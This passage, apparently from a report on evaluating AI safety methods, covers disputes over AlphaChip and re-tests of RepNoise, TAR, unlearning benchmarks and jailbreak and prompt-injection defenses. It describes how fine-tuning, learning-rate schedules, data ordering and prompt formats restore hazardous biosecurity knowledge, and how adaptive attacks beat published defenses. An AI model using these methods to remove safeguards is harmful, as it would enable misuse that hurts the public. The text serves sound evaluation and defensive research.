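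Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminum bars at the University of Maryland were picking up about seven signals a day, far more than cosmologists thought possible. Six other detectors found nothing. According to Feiten, Weber criticized all six experiments, and some of his own critics criticized five of them. Collins interviewed the scientists and found them judging each other's work partly by reputation, the size of the laboratory and even nationality. He inferred that they had no adequate scientific criteria. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since people may use poor criteria when better ones exist.

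The laser case was different because everyone agreed on what a working laser does, so the fourth premise was false. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin attacks the third premise. Physicists can calibrate an apparatus by giving it a substitute signal of known strength and checking whether it responds. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses using his method of analysis. The critics also applied his analysis to their own data and still found no gravitational waves, and Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false signals. People could establish all this without first agreeing whether gravitational waves were reaching the bars.

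According to a summary of his work at Cardiff University, Collins answered that one could dispute whether the electrical pulse used for calibration behaves like a gravitational wave. The pulse pushes one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration. In Collins's view, calibration ended the argument because the participants accepted limits on how they could interpret the results. Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, replies that the gravitational-wave case isn't typical, and that in most physics experiments there is little doubt that the substitute signal is adequate.

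Each of them is partly right, as the illustrative numbers show. If the method works and a test fails, the chance that the evaluator made a fault is $0.40/0.46\approx 0.87$. If the method is useless, the failure is no evidence of a fault, and the chance stays at 0.4. A convinced proponent and a convinced skeptic will therefore judge the same evaluator differently, as Collins observed. But a positive control gives both of them evidence about the evaluator from outside the disputed result. Doubts about the control weaken that evidence but don't eliminate it. If there is a 20% chance that the control doesn't carry over to the real test, and the probability of a fault is still 0.4 in that case, the overall probability of a fault is $0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.4=0.12$. One failure then leaves belief that the method works at 0.18, much closer to the 0.13 with a perfect control than to the 0.33 without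 one.

Franklin's position seems better for most alignment methods. Researchers can run the same probe on the proponents' own messages as a control, which resembles the disputed test far more closely than an electrical pulse resembles a gravitational wave. Collins's worry is more serious where nobody has confirmed examples of what the method is meant to detect. To test a probe for deception, researchers may have to instruct a model to lie, and a model that lies on request may differ internally from one that deceives on its own. Similarly, a planted example can show that a test of a jailbreak defense would have caught a successful attack, but only if the example resembles the real case.

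### Google's chip placement

Alignment disputes rarely produce both a detailed objection and a full rerun that answers it, but a long dispute over chip design did. In 2021, Google researchers published a paper in *Nature* on a system, now called AlphaChip, that decides where to place a chip's macros (large components such as blocks of memory). It uses reinforcement learning, trying many layouts, receiving a score for each and adjusting itself to score better. The paper reported that the system produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts.

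*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a 2023 paper by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, found that the system did not outperform existing techniques, including simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and becomes steadily less likely to accept changes that make the layout worse.

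The Register (2023) reported the reply of two of the *Nature* paper's lead authors, Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, that the San Diego team hadn't implemented the method accurately. In particular, it had skipped pre-training, in which the system practices on other chip designs before it sees the one it has to lay out. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, gave the full list of complaints. The San Diego team then reran the work for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. The main differences were these:

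| | *Nature* paper | 2023 evaluation | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 chip blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released checkpoint, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs collecting practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Manufacturing generation | Below 7 nanometers | 45 and 12 nanometers | 45, 12 and 7 nanometers |

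#### The case for each side in 2023

Goldie and colleagues compare evaluating AlphaChip without pre-training to testing AlphaGo on its first game of Go. In the *Nature* paper, on a public processor design called Ariane, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it reached in 6 hours with it. They also argue that the San Diego team stopped training too early. Training curves were available for four of the six test designs, and none had levelled off. Google engineers had warned the team before publication about the low computing power and the older chip types. As evidence that AlphaChip works, Goldie and colleagues cite its use in three generations of Google's own AI chips and a blind internal comparison on 20 chip blocks. It beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest ties.

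The evaluators had reasons for skipping pre-training. Google's public code came without scripts for it, although Goldie and colleagues reply that pre-training means only running the system on several examples, which the code always allowed. Google's own documentation weakens the objection more. Cheng and colleagues quote a January 2022 version that described results on Ariane without pre-training as "comparable or better" than the paper's results with it. They add that the *Nature* paper had shown benefits from pre-training only for speed and the score used in training, not for the quality of finished chips.

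The authors clearly name specific departures from their method, with numbers. They had also stated the most important requirement in advance, since by their count the word "pre-train" appears 37 times in the *Nature* paper. The documentation made this requirement less clear, and an evaluator who relied on it made an understandable choice, but the 2023 test still left out part of the published method. The complaint about older chips is weaker, because the authors say their scoring rule may need adjusting for those chips, which reads more like a limit they noticed later than one they had announced.

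AlphaChip's developers did not apply the objection equally to successes. They rejected bad results obtained without pre-training, but Google's documentation presented good results without it as a success. They also pointed out that even this "hamstrung" version had beaten RePlAce, an older academic tool. That argument is fair if the omissions could only have hurt AlphaChip. The evaluators question the comparison because the *Nature* paper had used a version of RePlAce that RePlAce's developers retired in January 2021.

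The objection implicitly predicted that AlphaChip would do better with pre-training, more computing power and longer training. But that improvement would overturn the evaluation only if it made AlphaChip better than simulated annealing.

#### What the rerun found

In August 2024 Google released a pre-trained checkpoint, so the evaluators could test the prediction with the authors' own weights. They doubled the length of training, and when a run on one of the larger designs failed to settle, they repeated it up to twice. They also had something close to a positive control, because Google had published the result of its own run on Ariane. The score there is a *proxy cost*, a quick stand-in for the quality of the finished chip:

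$$\text{cost}=\text{wire length}+0.5\times\text{density}+0.5\times\text{congestion}$$

Lower scores are better, and Google's run had reached 0.787. Cheng and colleagues got 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with the checkpoint, so on this design they ran the system at least as well as Google had. Simulated annealing got 0.750 in 11 hours on 80 processor threads, while the run with the checkpoint took 55 hours on eight GPUs and 576 threads.

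Across three designs, each in three manufacturing generations, annealing reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases and produced shorter wiring in seven. AlphaChip had better timing in most cases, and its three wins on proxy cost were all on the largest design.

The objection was correct that pre-training matters. On BlackParrot, a larger processor design, it lowered the cost at 45 nanometers from 1.057 to 0.970, closing about half the gap to annealing's 0.878. On a design with four copies of Ariane, training from scratch never converged, while the pre-trained checkpoint reached 0.707, slightly worse than annealing's 0.693. But on the largest design at 7 nanometers, the system failed without pre-training and beat annealing with it, at a cost of 1.063 against 1.139.

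The rerun supported Goldie and colleagues on another point. The 2023 evaluation had found that AlphaChip's wiring improved by up to 10% when it received a rough initial layout from a commercial tool, which suggested hidden help from that tool. Goldie and colleagues called that experiment contrived and reported no such effect in their own test. The evaluators no longer found the effect either when they used newer code, longer training and a different version of Ariane.

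The updated assessment lists the complaint about computing power as fully answered, which is too generous because the *Nature* paper used twice as many GPUs and twice as many collecting programs. Both sides cite the same 2022 paper by Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues cite its finding that more GPUs gave better layouts, while Cheng and colleagues cite its advice that eight are enough for the recommended training setup. The 2022 experiment tried at most eight GPUs, so it can't show how sixteen would perform.

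An independent ruling might have helped, but *Nature* didn't run the comparison itself. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that the journal had attached a warning to the paper and withdrawn a favorable commentary by Kahng, one of the San Diego evaluators. A year later, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum, which the authors regard as vindication. The evaluators say that as of November 2025 no outside team had published a successful reproduction.

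In 2023 the objection was strong enough that the evaluation should have moved readers very little. A reader who gave AlphaChip's claimed advantage a probability of 0.5, and put the chance of a serious fault in the evaluation at 0.8, would have ended at 0.46. After the rerun, 0.05 to 0.1 seems a more reasonable chance of a serious fault when judging whether AlphaChip generally beats well-run simulated annealing on public designs. That lowers the probability that it does to between 0.13 and 0.17. The tests on public designs are weak evidence about the separate claim that AlphaChip helped Google design its own chips, because Google's chip blocks are secret and may suit the system better. But the blind comparison didn't include simulated annealing, so it can't show that AlphaChip would beat that method.

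If the authors now reply that sixteen GPUs would change the result, they should say by how much and on which designs. They are well placed to find out. A critic named Madden told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself.

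## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training: checking versions, code and settings

The chip evaluators spent more than two years answering complaints about a version of AlphaChip that they had built themselves. Evaluators can avoid much of this kind of dispute by testing what the proponents released, in the way the proponents tested it. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with RepNoise and TAR, the two tamper-resistant methods from the first section. Both defenses are now mainly of historical interest, but the re-evaluation is still a good example of how to answer the objection before anyone raises it.

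### What the developers claimed

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced RepNoise. It adds one term to the basic unlearning recipe, so that training minimizes

$$L_{\text{retain}}-\beta\,L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{noise}}$$

where $L_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fix how much each term counts. Without the noise term, the training mostly changed the last few layers and left the harmful information intact in earlier ones.

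Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 after these attacks, and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13. Rosati and colleagues warned that higher learning rates and more data could still defeat RepNoise, as could harmful questions from a different dataset.

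Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR. After a first round of unlearning, TAR training repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how confidently the fine-tuned copy predicts hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the copy less confident, while keeping the model's behavior on other text steady.

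If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the training minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all tokens. The developers first tried raising the attacker's error, but that obstructed only the first few steps of fine-tuning.

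They measured success on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful for making weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The first version of the paper reports 28 attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most lasting 1,000 steps and some lasting 5,000. After the attacks, the defended model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions averaged 31.3%, compared with 57% to 60% for four other unlearning methods and 70.5% for the undefended model. According to the abstract, attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

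The claim covered only attackers who fine-tune the model using far less computing power than it took to train it. Two of the 28 attacks defeated TAR, both using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this weakness and expected that future work could easily fix it.

### Testing the defenses on their developers' terms

Qi and colleagues chose these two defenses partly because their developers had clearly stated the threat model and the conditions for failure. The team then made several choices that each rule out one or more of the six kinds of objection:

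| Choice | Objection it rules out |
|---|---|
| Test the checkpoints that the developers released | Faulty execution, poor settings or a missing ingredient in the defense |
| Use the newer TAR checkpoint, as its developers asked | Wrong version |
| Run the developers' own attacks, with their code and settings | Use outside the stated scope |
| Keep the developers' questions and scoring | Wrong measure |
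| Run the RepNoise attacks on the undefended model too | Baseline given more effort |

They also contacted both groups of developers to check that they had reimplemented the methods correctly.

For RepNoise, the team changed only whether the fine-tuning examples were shuffled. The original code always presented them in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. The team first kept that order and reproduced the published scores as a positive control. They then turned on random shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

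TAR did no better. The team ran three of the TAR developers' attacks five times each. The published accuracies fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported their results correctly. But the best run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions, not far below the undefended model's 71%.

| | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | Harmfulness stays near 0.1 after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples | The safeguard survives thousands of steps of fine-tuning |
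| Limits stated by the developers | Higher learning rates, more data, harmful questions from another dataset | Fine-tuning only, limited computing power, fails against the cheaper form of fine-tuning |
| Original evidence | One fixed data order for each setting | Average over 28 attacks |
| What the new test required | The same attacks must fail in all five data orders | Three of the same attacks must fail in all five data orders |
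| Outcome | Defense fails at two of three learning rates | Defense fails against all three attacks |

The claim was that no attack within certain limits succeeds, so the run that counts is the one of the five where the attack scored highest. The attacks raised the score on the biosecurity test by about 35 percentage points, which is too much for lucky guessing to explain. The test has 1,273 questions, so chance moves a score by only about 1.4 points, and picking the highest of five runs adds less than 2 points on average.

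A single run can easily miss such a weakness. If a fraction $p$ of runs succeeds, the chance of seeing at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If an attack has a $p=0.3$ chance of succeeding on each run, one run misses the weakness 70% of the time, while five runs with different seeds find it 83% of the time. But five runs are much better at refuting a defense than at supporting one. If all five fail, the attack's success rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 runs with no successes.

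### Changing the trainer, the schedule and the prompt

After these reruns, Qi and colleagues changed other parts of the original tests. In effect, this applied the objection to the developers' successes.

The team first replaced the developers' fine-tuning programs with a widely used one from the company Hugging Face. RepNoise then gave no visible protection at any of the three learning rates, and the attacks on TAR generally became more reliable. One likely reason is that the RepNoise program mistakenly counted the model's errors on every token, including the filler tokens. The phishing evaluator in our earlier example made much the same mistake, which made the method look worse. In RepNoise's case, the mistake probably weakened the developers' own test attack, which made their defense look better. The two programs also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much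 the filler tokens mattered.

A second problem with the RepNoise data was that about three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data the developers had used to train and attack the defense. Qi's team kept this overlap in the main comparison to preserve the original test. They then repeated the attack with 4,986 new examples and 699 new questions that didn't overlap with each other or with the defense's training data. RepNoise still made no noticeable difference. Reporting both results was useful because a proponent could have objected to the first alone for its flawed data, or to the second alone for departing from the original test.

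For TAR, the team changed how the learning rate rises and falls during the attack. The attack then succeeded consistently with practically the same amount of compute. The team found the weakness by studying why some of the original attacks failed. The model's error jumped sharply in the first few steps of those attacks, so TAR's protection seemed to depend on fine-tuning being unstable at the start. The developers' 28 attacks didn't include this change to the learning rate, but it was clearly within their threat model.

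Even the wording around a question could change the result. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. On this test, TAR's first checkpoint scored 24%, no better than guessing. When the team put the same questions in the format in which Llama 3 normally receives a user's message, and had GPT-4o or a person read the answers, it scored above 45%. The model had kept much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost in the first test.

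TAR's developers released their second checkpoint after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. The new checkpoint no longer had the prompt problem, so a paper that tested only the old one would have been open to a valid objection about the version. But the new checkpoint often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. The team tested two prompt formats and reported the result from whichever favored TAR.

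The developers could reply that they measured capability with multiple-choice questions on other subjects, on which they reported a drop from about 67% to 55%. That is a weak defense of the abstract, which says TAR preserves "benign capabilities" without limiting the claim to multiple-choice tests.

### How TAR's developers replied

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported two faults in their work. One was that the text covering knowledge TAR was supposed to preserve contained a good deal of the material it was supposed to make the model forget. They cleaned the data and retrained with the same method and settings, which produced the second checkpoint.

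The other fault affected the order of the examples. Part of a Hugging Face library had silently replaced the developers' random seeds with a default seed, so the test attacks repeated data orders from the defense's training. After correcting this, the developers found, as Qi and colleagues had, that robustness at 1,000 steps varied with the order, though they still found it consistent at 500 steps. The revised paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands, and averages results over three seeds for each of 26 attacks.

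This is a good reply because it identifies specific faults that outsiders can check, and because the developers applied the criticism to results that had favored them. But the original claim of resistance for thousands of steps has failed, and the claim of hundreds is new. Qi's team always used 1,000 steps, so their attacks neither support nor refute the new claim. The developers illustrate it with five repeats of one attack, all of which met the same resistance for 500 steps. That is better evidence than five passes reported without detail, though it covers only one attack.

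The narrower claim is also less useful to anyone releasing a model. Delaying an attacker helps if someone will step in before the attack succeeds, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded the model, and anyone who can run 500 steps can usually run 1,000.

Reporting the worst result alongside the average would also help. In the revised paper, biosecurity accuracy after an attack averages 35.2%. That average could result from all 26 attacks ending near 35%, or from 20 failing completely at 25% while six restored the model to 69%. In the second case, the safeguard would be useless against anyone who tries several attacks. In the first version, only two of the 28 attacks broke TAR, so they barely affected the average.

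### Was the method ever meant to survive fine-tuning?

Proponents of ordinary unlearning often reply instead that their method was never meant to withstand later fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested two such methods, RMU and LLMU, as baselines. Both lowered biosecurity accuracy to about 30%, and fine-tuning brought it back up to about 58%. If RMU's developers claimed only that the released model no longer answers hazardous questions, the 58% doesn't contradict them. The RepNoise and TAR developers can't give this reply, because their main claim was resistance to fine-tuning.

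For other methods, the answer depends on whether the proponents said that the model no longer *shows* the knowledge or no longer *has* it. Qi and colleagues propose a test of the stronger claim. If the knowledge is gone, fine-tuning on data that don't contain it shouldn't bring it back. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. For TAR, fine-tuning on ordinary biology text, which the method was designed to leave alone, restored most of the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions.

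In some runs, the same fine-tuning on biology text also restored accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity, which TAR had damaged as a side effect. Biology text is unlikely to teach cybersecurity, so the model probably still had the knowledge, and fine-tuning made it accessible again rather than teaching it afresh. An evaluator could check this more directly by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the hazardous material.

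Both groups of developers had reported more favorable results. Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise could resist fine-tuning on harmless examples. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, and its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, while its economics accuracy rose by 5 points. They used a much lower learning rate than Qi's team did, so the results are compatible. Some harmless fine-tuning leaves the safeguard in place, which is enough for a user who wants to adapt the model without breaking the safeguard by accident. But other harmless fine-tuning removes the safeguard, which refutes the claim that the information is gone.

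A valid scope reply may still remove the reason for using the method. If a company runs a model on its own servers and lets nobody fine-tune it, unlearning can be useful even if fine-tuning would reverse it. But if the company publishes the weights, the same reply amounts to admitting that the method doesn't protect against an obvious kind of misuse. A judge can ask the proponents whether they would recommend the method for an open-weight release. If they would, their claim has to cover fine-tuning.

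As the first section noted, unlearning is still fragile in 2026, and even compressing the model can weaken it. Removing the knowledge is often difficult even before anyone tampers with the model, and the choice of settings strongly affects which methods seem to remove it.

### One shared setting or a search for each method

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, studied unlearning in models that take images as well as text. Of the eight earlier benchmarks they listed, five used the same training settings for every method. This can make the comparison unfair, because the methods change the model in different ways, and a learning rate that suits one can be far too low or too high for another.

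They demonstrate this with two methods, RMU and KL Min, on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The score is accuracy on the knowledge to keep minus accuracy on the knowledge to forget, so higher is better. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU scored clearly higher and KL Min seemed to do nothing. With $5\times10^{-5}$, KL Min scored much higher than RMU. Two evaluators who each used a single learning rate for both methods could therefore have reported opposite winners without making any mistake in their code.

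The authors then compared nine methods on LLaVA and on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The models had to forget some of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits while keeping the rest. For each one, five examples served for training and ten for testing. Every method got its own search:

| Method | How it works | Learning rate chosen, in millionths (LLaVA / Qwen) | Rank (LLaVA / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
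| GA | Raises the error on the forget set | 1 / 2 | 8 / 8 |
| GADiff | Does the same and lowers the error on the retain set | 50 / 10 | 1 / 2 |
| KL Min | Like GA, but keeps other predictions close to the original model's | 50 / 20 | 3 / 7 |
| NPO | Like GA, but pushes less as forgetting proceeds | 10 / 10 | 9 / 9 |
| IDK | Trains the model to say that it doesn't know | 200 / 200 | 2 / 3 |
| LLMU | Like GA, but also trains unrelated answers | 50 / 20 | 7 / 6 |
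| SCRUB | Pushes predictions away from the original model's on the forget set only | 100 / 100 | 4 / 1 |
| RMU | Scrambles the activations for the forget set | 50 / 50 | 5 / 4 |
| MANU | Removes the neurons most important to the forget set | None | 6 / 5 |

On LLaVA, the best learning rate for IDK was 200 times the best one for GA. The range of learning rates that work can also be narrow. With IDK, only the highest of the four learning rates made Qwen forget fruits, and the other three had practically no effect.

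GADiff, the basic recipe from the start of this report, came first and second. The newer MANU had beaten it on an earlier benchmark with shared settings. Better tuning may explain part of the reversal, but not necessarily all of it, because Chew and colleagues also used different knowledge and scored the methods on unseen examples.

None of the nine methods solved the problem. On LLaVA, GADiff reduced accuracy at classifying images from the forget set from 74.9% to 4.3%, but accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 72.3% to 48.5%. After RMU, Qwen recognized only 2.5% of the images it was meant to forget but still answered 83.9% of the corresponding text questions, so an evaluator who tested only with images would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

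The search was small, with four settings for most methods and six for three of them. On each model, six of the eight chosen learning rates were at the edge of the range searched, so a better one may lie just outside. The objection is strongest for KL Min. On Qwen, it left forget-set accuracy on images unchanged at 88.8%, but the search stopped at a learning rate of 2e-5. On LLaVA, it had done nothing at 1e-5 and had needed 5e-5. Its proponents could reasonably object that the evaluators never tried a suitable setting on Qwen, and a few more runs would settle the matter. Whenever the best setting is at the edge of the range, the evaluator should widen the range before reporting a failure. Competitions partly avoid the problem by having entrants tune their own unlearning methods.

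### Showing the tuning budget as a curve

Instead of deciding how many settings are enough, an evaluator can plot a curve showing how well each method does with every number of settings up to the largest number tried.

Take two imaginary unlearning methods. Method A scores 30 with any setting. Method B scores 50 with one setting in ten and 0 with the others. If someone tries $n$ random settings and keeps the best, method B's average score is $50\,(1-0.9^n)$:

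| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Method B | 5 | 20 | 33 | 44 | 50 |

An evaluator who tries five settings will usually find that A is better, and a proponent who tries 50 will find that B is. Each result is correct for the number of settings tried. The curves cross at nine settings, which is much more useful to know than either result alone, because a developer who can do only a few runs then knows to use A.

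Real scores vary more than this, but the evaluator can draw the same curve from a single batch of runs. Suppose they try $N$ settings, drawn at random from a range fixed in advance, and rank them by their scores on validation data. Let $t_i$ be the held-out score of the setting with the $i$-th lowest validation score. The average held-out score after trying $n$ settings is then

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\;t_i$$

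where the fraction is the chance that setting $i$ has the best validation score among $n$ settings picked at random from the $N$. The right-hand end of the curve is the least certain, because it depends on only a few of the best runs. It helps to draw a second version with computing time on the horizontal axis. For a defense, the horizontal axis can instead show the attacker's effort.

The curve also helps in judging an objection about settings. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the objection has merit and the evaluator should continue the search. If it has been flat over many tries, more tries within the same range are unlikely to help, and the method's proponents would have to name a setting outside that range and predict what it will achieve.

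All this works only if the evaluator chooses settings without looking at the final test. Suppose each of 50 settings would score 50% in the long run. On a test with 100 questions, chance moves each score by about 5 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 61% on average. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because all settings are tested on the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. But it always favors whoever tried more settings, so it can make one of two equally good methods look better.

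Chew and colleagues chose their settings on the training examples, because five examples per concept were too few to set some aside for validation. This avoids tuning on the test data, but it can favor settings that make the model forget the training pictures of the Tokyo Tower while it still recognizes the tower in new ones. They recommend using a separate validation set when more data is available.

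## Jailbreak defenses: checking the attack, and which defense was tested

A jailbreak defense will look stronger than it is if the evaluator runs the attack badly, and weaker than it is if the evaluator implements the defense badly. In the second case, its developers can reply that the attack only beat a poor copy.

Researchers met both problems earlier with image classifiers, and some of their solutions also help with language models.

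### Planting a success for the attack to find

When an attack fails, either the defense works or the attack was too weak to find a weakness that exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a positive control for the attack. They alter the defended model so that a successful input certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one. Suppose a defense claims that no change to a picture up to some size $\epsilon$ will alter its label. For each picture, the test goes as follows:

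1. Make many altered copies of the picture. In some of them the change is well below $\epsilon$, and in others it is exactly $\epsilon$, the largest change the claim covers.
2. Run all the copies through the defended model up to its last layer, and record the activations.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the mildly altered copies in one class and the strongly altered copies in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
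4. Attach the new layer to the rest of the defended model. Every strongly altered copy is now a successful attack, because it stays within the limit and gets a different label from the original.
5. Run the original attack on this altered model and record whether it finds any successful input.
6. Try a similar number of random changes, to see how hard the task is.

The attack's score is the percentage of pictures on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 95%. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, a passing score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

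Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, so an attack has to change the label and get past the detector. The researchers run the test twice for these defenses. In one version, the planted successes are pictures that the detector accepts. In the other, the attack must instead find pictures that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both.

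The researchers applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Others had already broken nine of those 11 defenses. In one of the remaining two evaluations, the attack found the planted success for only 4% of pictures because a bug let part of the model change while the attack ran. Fixing the bug and lengthening the attack raised that share to 100% and cut the defended model's accuracy under attack from the published 60% to 1% or less. The other evaluation used an attack that ignored the defense's detector. An attack that accounted for the detector cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

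The test also wrongly passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked but the evaluation gave it the wrong labels, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's errors. The test couldn't reveal this because the altered model starts out with no errors. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. The test also wrongly failed four of the 13 stronger attacks that later broke these defenses.

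These counts give a rough idea of how much a result should move a reader. Nine of the 13 stronger attacks passed, compared with two of the 13 original ones. For a reader who gives an attack a 50% chance of being strong enough, a pass raises that to

$$\frac{9}{9+2}\approx 0.82$$

and a failure lowers it to $4/(4+11)\approx 0.27$. The numbers are small, and all 13 defenses turned out to be breakable, so this is only a guide.

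Defenders can't dismiss an attack that succeeded within the stated limits for missing planted examples, because an attack needs a positive control only when it fails.

### What carries over to language models

The reasoning behind the test also applies to language models, but the construction doesn't transfer directly because it relies on a numerical limit on how far a picture may change and a model that chooses between fixed labels. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts, and language models can answer in free text.

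An evaluator could instead train a copy of the defended model to give in to one kind of phrasing, and see whether the attack finds it. But the difficulty would be hard to set. An image model's output usually changes gradually as the picture does, which gives the attack something to follow. With a planted phrase, the attacker might get no hint until it happens to use the phrase, so even an excellent attack could fail. Zimmermann and colleagues expect researchers who propose unusual defenses to develop their own versions of the test.

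A simpler control is to run the attack on the undefended model. This shows whether the attack works at all, but not whether it can work against the defense. Another control is to compare several attacks, because one success proves that a jailbreak existed for the others to find.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, overcame 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Some of these defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. An automated attack succeeded within 800 tries on 69% of 29 combinations of task, model and defense. Participants in an open competition collectively succeeded on all 29. The automated attack therefore failed on roughly nine combinations for which a successful input existed, so an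 evaluator who ran only that attack would have overestimated the defenses.

The same automated attack succeeded on only 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, and on 47% with a defense called Spotlighting. The attack therefore failed on 53% of tasks with Spotlighting, but the defense accounts for only 28 percentage points of that, because 25% already failed without it.

### Sabre: four versions of one defense

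Sabre is a defense that filters noise out of a picture or sound recording before a model classifies it. A leading security conference accepted the Sabre paper for 2024. Carlini (2024) tested the defense and describes the results in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

The published results already looked odd. On a set of speech recordings, the defended model got 83.6% right normally but up to 95.7% right under attack. It also kept about 93% accuracy on pictures against changes large enough to turn any picture solid gray. Nobody can tell what a solid gray picture used to show, so a strong enough attack should have brought accuracy down to guessing. The exchange then went through four rounds:

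1. Carlini found that the evaluation code gave the attack misleading information about the filter. He corrected one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both handwritten digits and small color photographs. The authors accepted that this broke the code they had released.
2. The authors added a step that rounds pixel values, which the paper hadn't described. They told Carlini that they had always intended it and had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. The rounding code had a bug that also misled the attack. After another one-line change, the attack succeeded on all the photographs and on 21% of the digits, compared with 13% in a 2017 paper for rounding alone. The authors replied that the defense needed different adjustments for photographs. Carlini had trained the photograph model himself with their code, because they hadn't been able to supply one.
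3. In late May 2024 the authors released their own trained model, along with about 300 lines of changes that included a new kind of rounding. Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% the same day.
4. In June the authors removed all the rounding and said that this version matched the paper's experiments. When Carlini ran their evaluation on photographs, accuracy under attack was 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. He changed one setting of the attack, and accuracy fell to 4%.

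The objection in the second round was reasonable, since Carlini's copy might have differed from the authors'. Supplying a trained model was the right way to settle it, and that model failed too. But the authors had said earlier that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre, left out of the first code release by accident. If the fourth version matched the original experiments, that account can't be true. Each change came after a failure and none of the new versions withstood attack, a pattern Lakatos called degenerating.

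Carlini prints the authors' reply to his criticisms of the paper, but gives their explanations of the code changes in his own words. They say that accuracy can rise under attack because the filter has a stronger effect when there is more noise. On the gray pictures, they agree with the theory but say it doesn't guarantee that any attack will find the necessary changes. They are right, but they concede the main point, because the gray picture is in effect an attack already known to succeed, and the attacks in their evaluation missed it.

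Sabre's authors also write that by "adaptive attacks" they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and that designing attacks against Sabre was outside the paper's scope. That limit would be valid if the paper had stated it, but according to Carlini, the paper claimed robustness against adaptive attacks without explaining its unusual use of the term.

### Fix a named version before testing

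Both sides can avoid a dispute like this by agreeing on the exact version of the defense before the test. For a language model defense, that means the code, trained weights, settings and prompt format. For a commercial service, the evaluator may only be able to record the product name and the date.

The proponents should then run their own evaluation on that version and confirm that the results match the published ones. Sabre's fourth version would have failed this check, because the two figures, 100% and 93%, don't match. Any later change creates a new version, which needs its own test.

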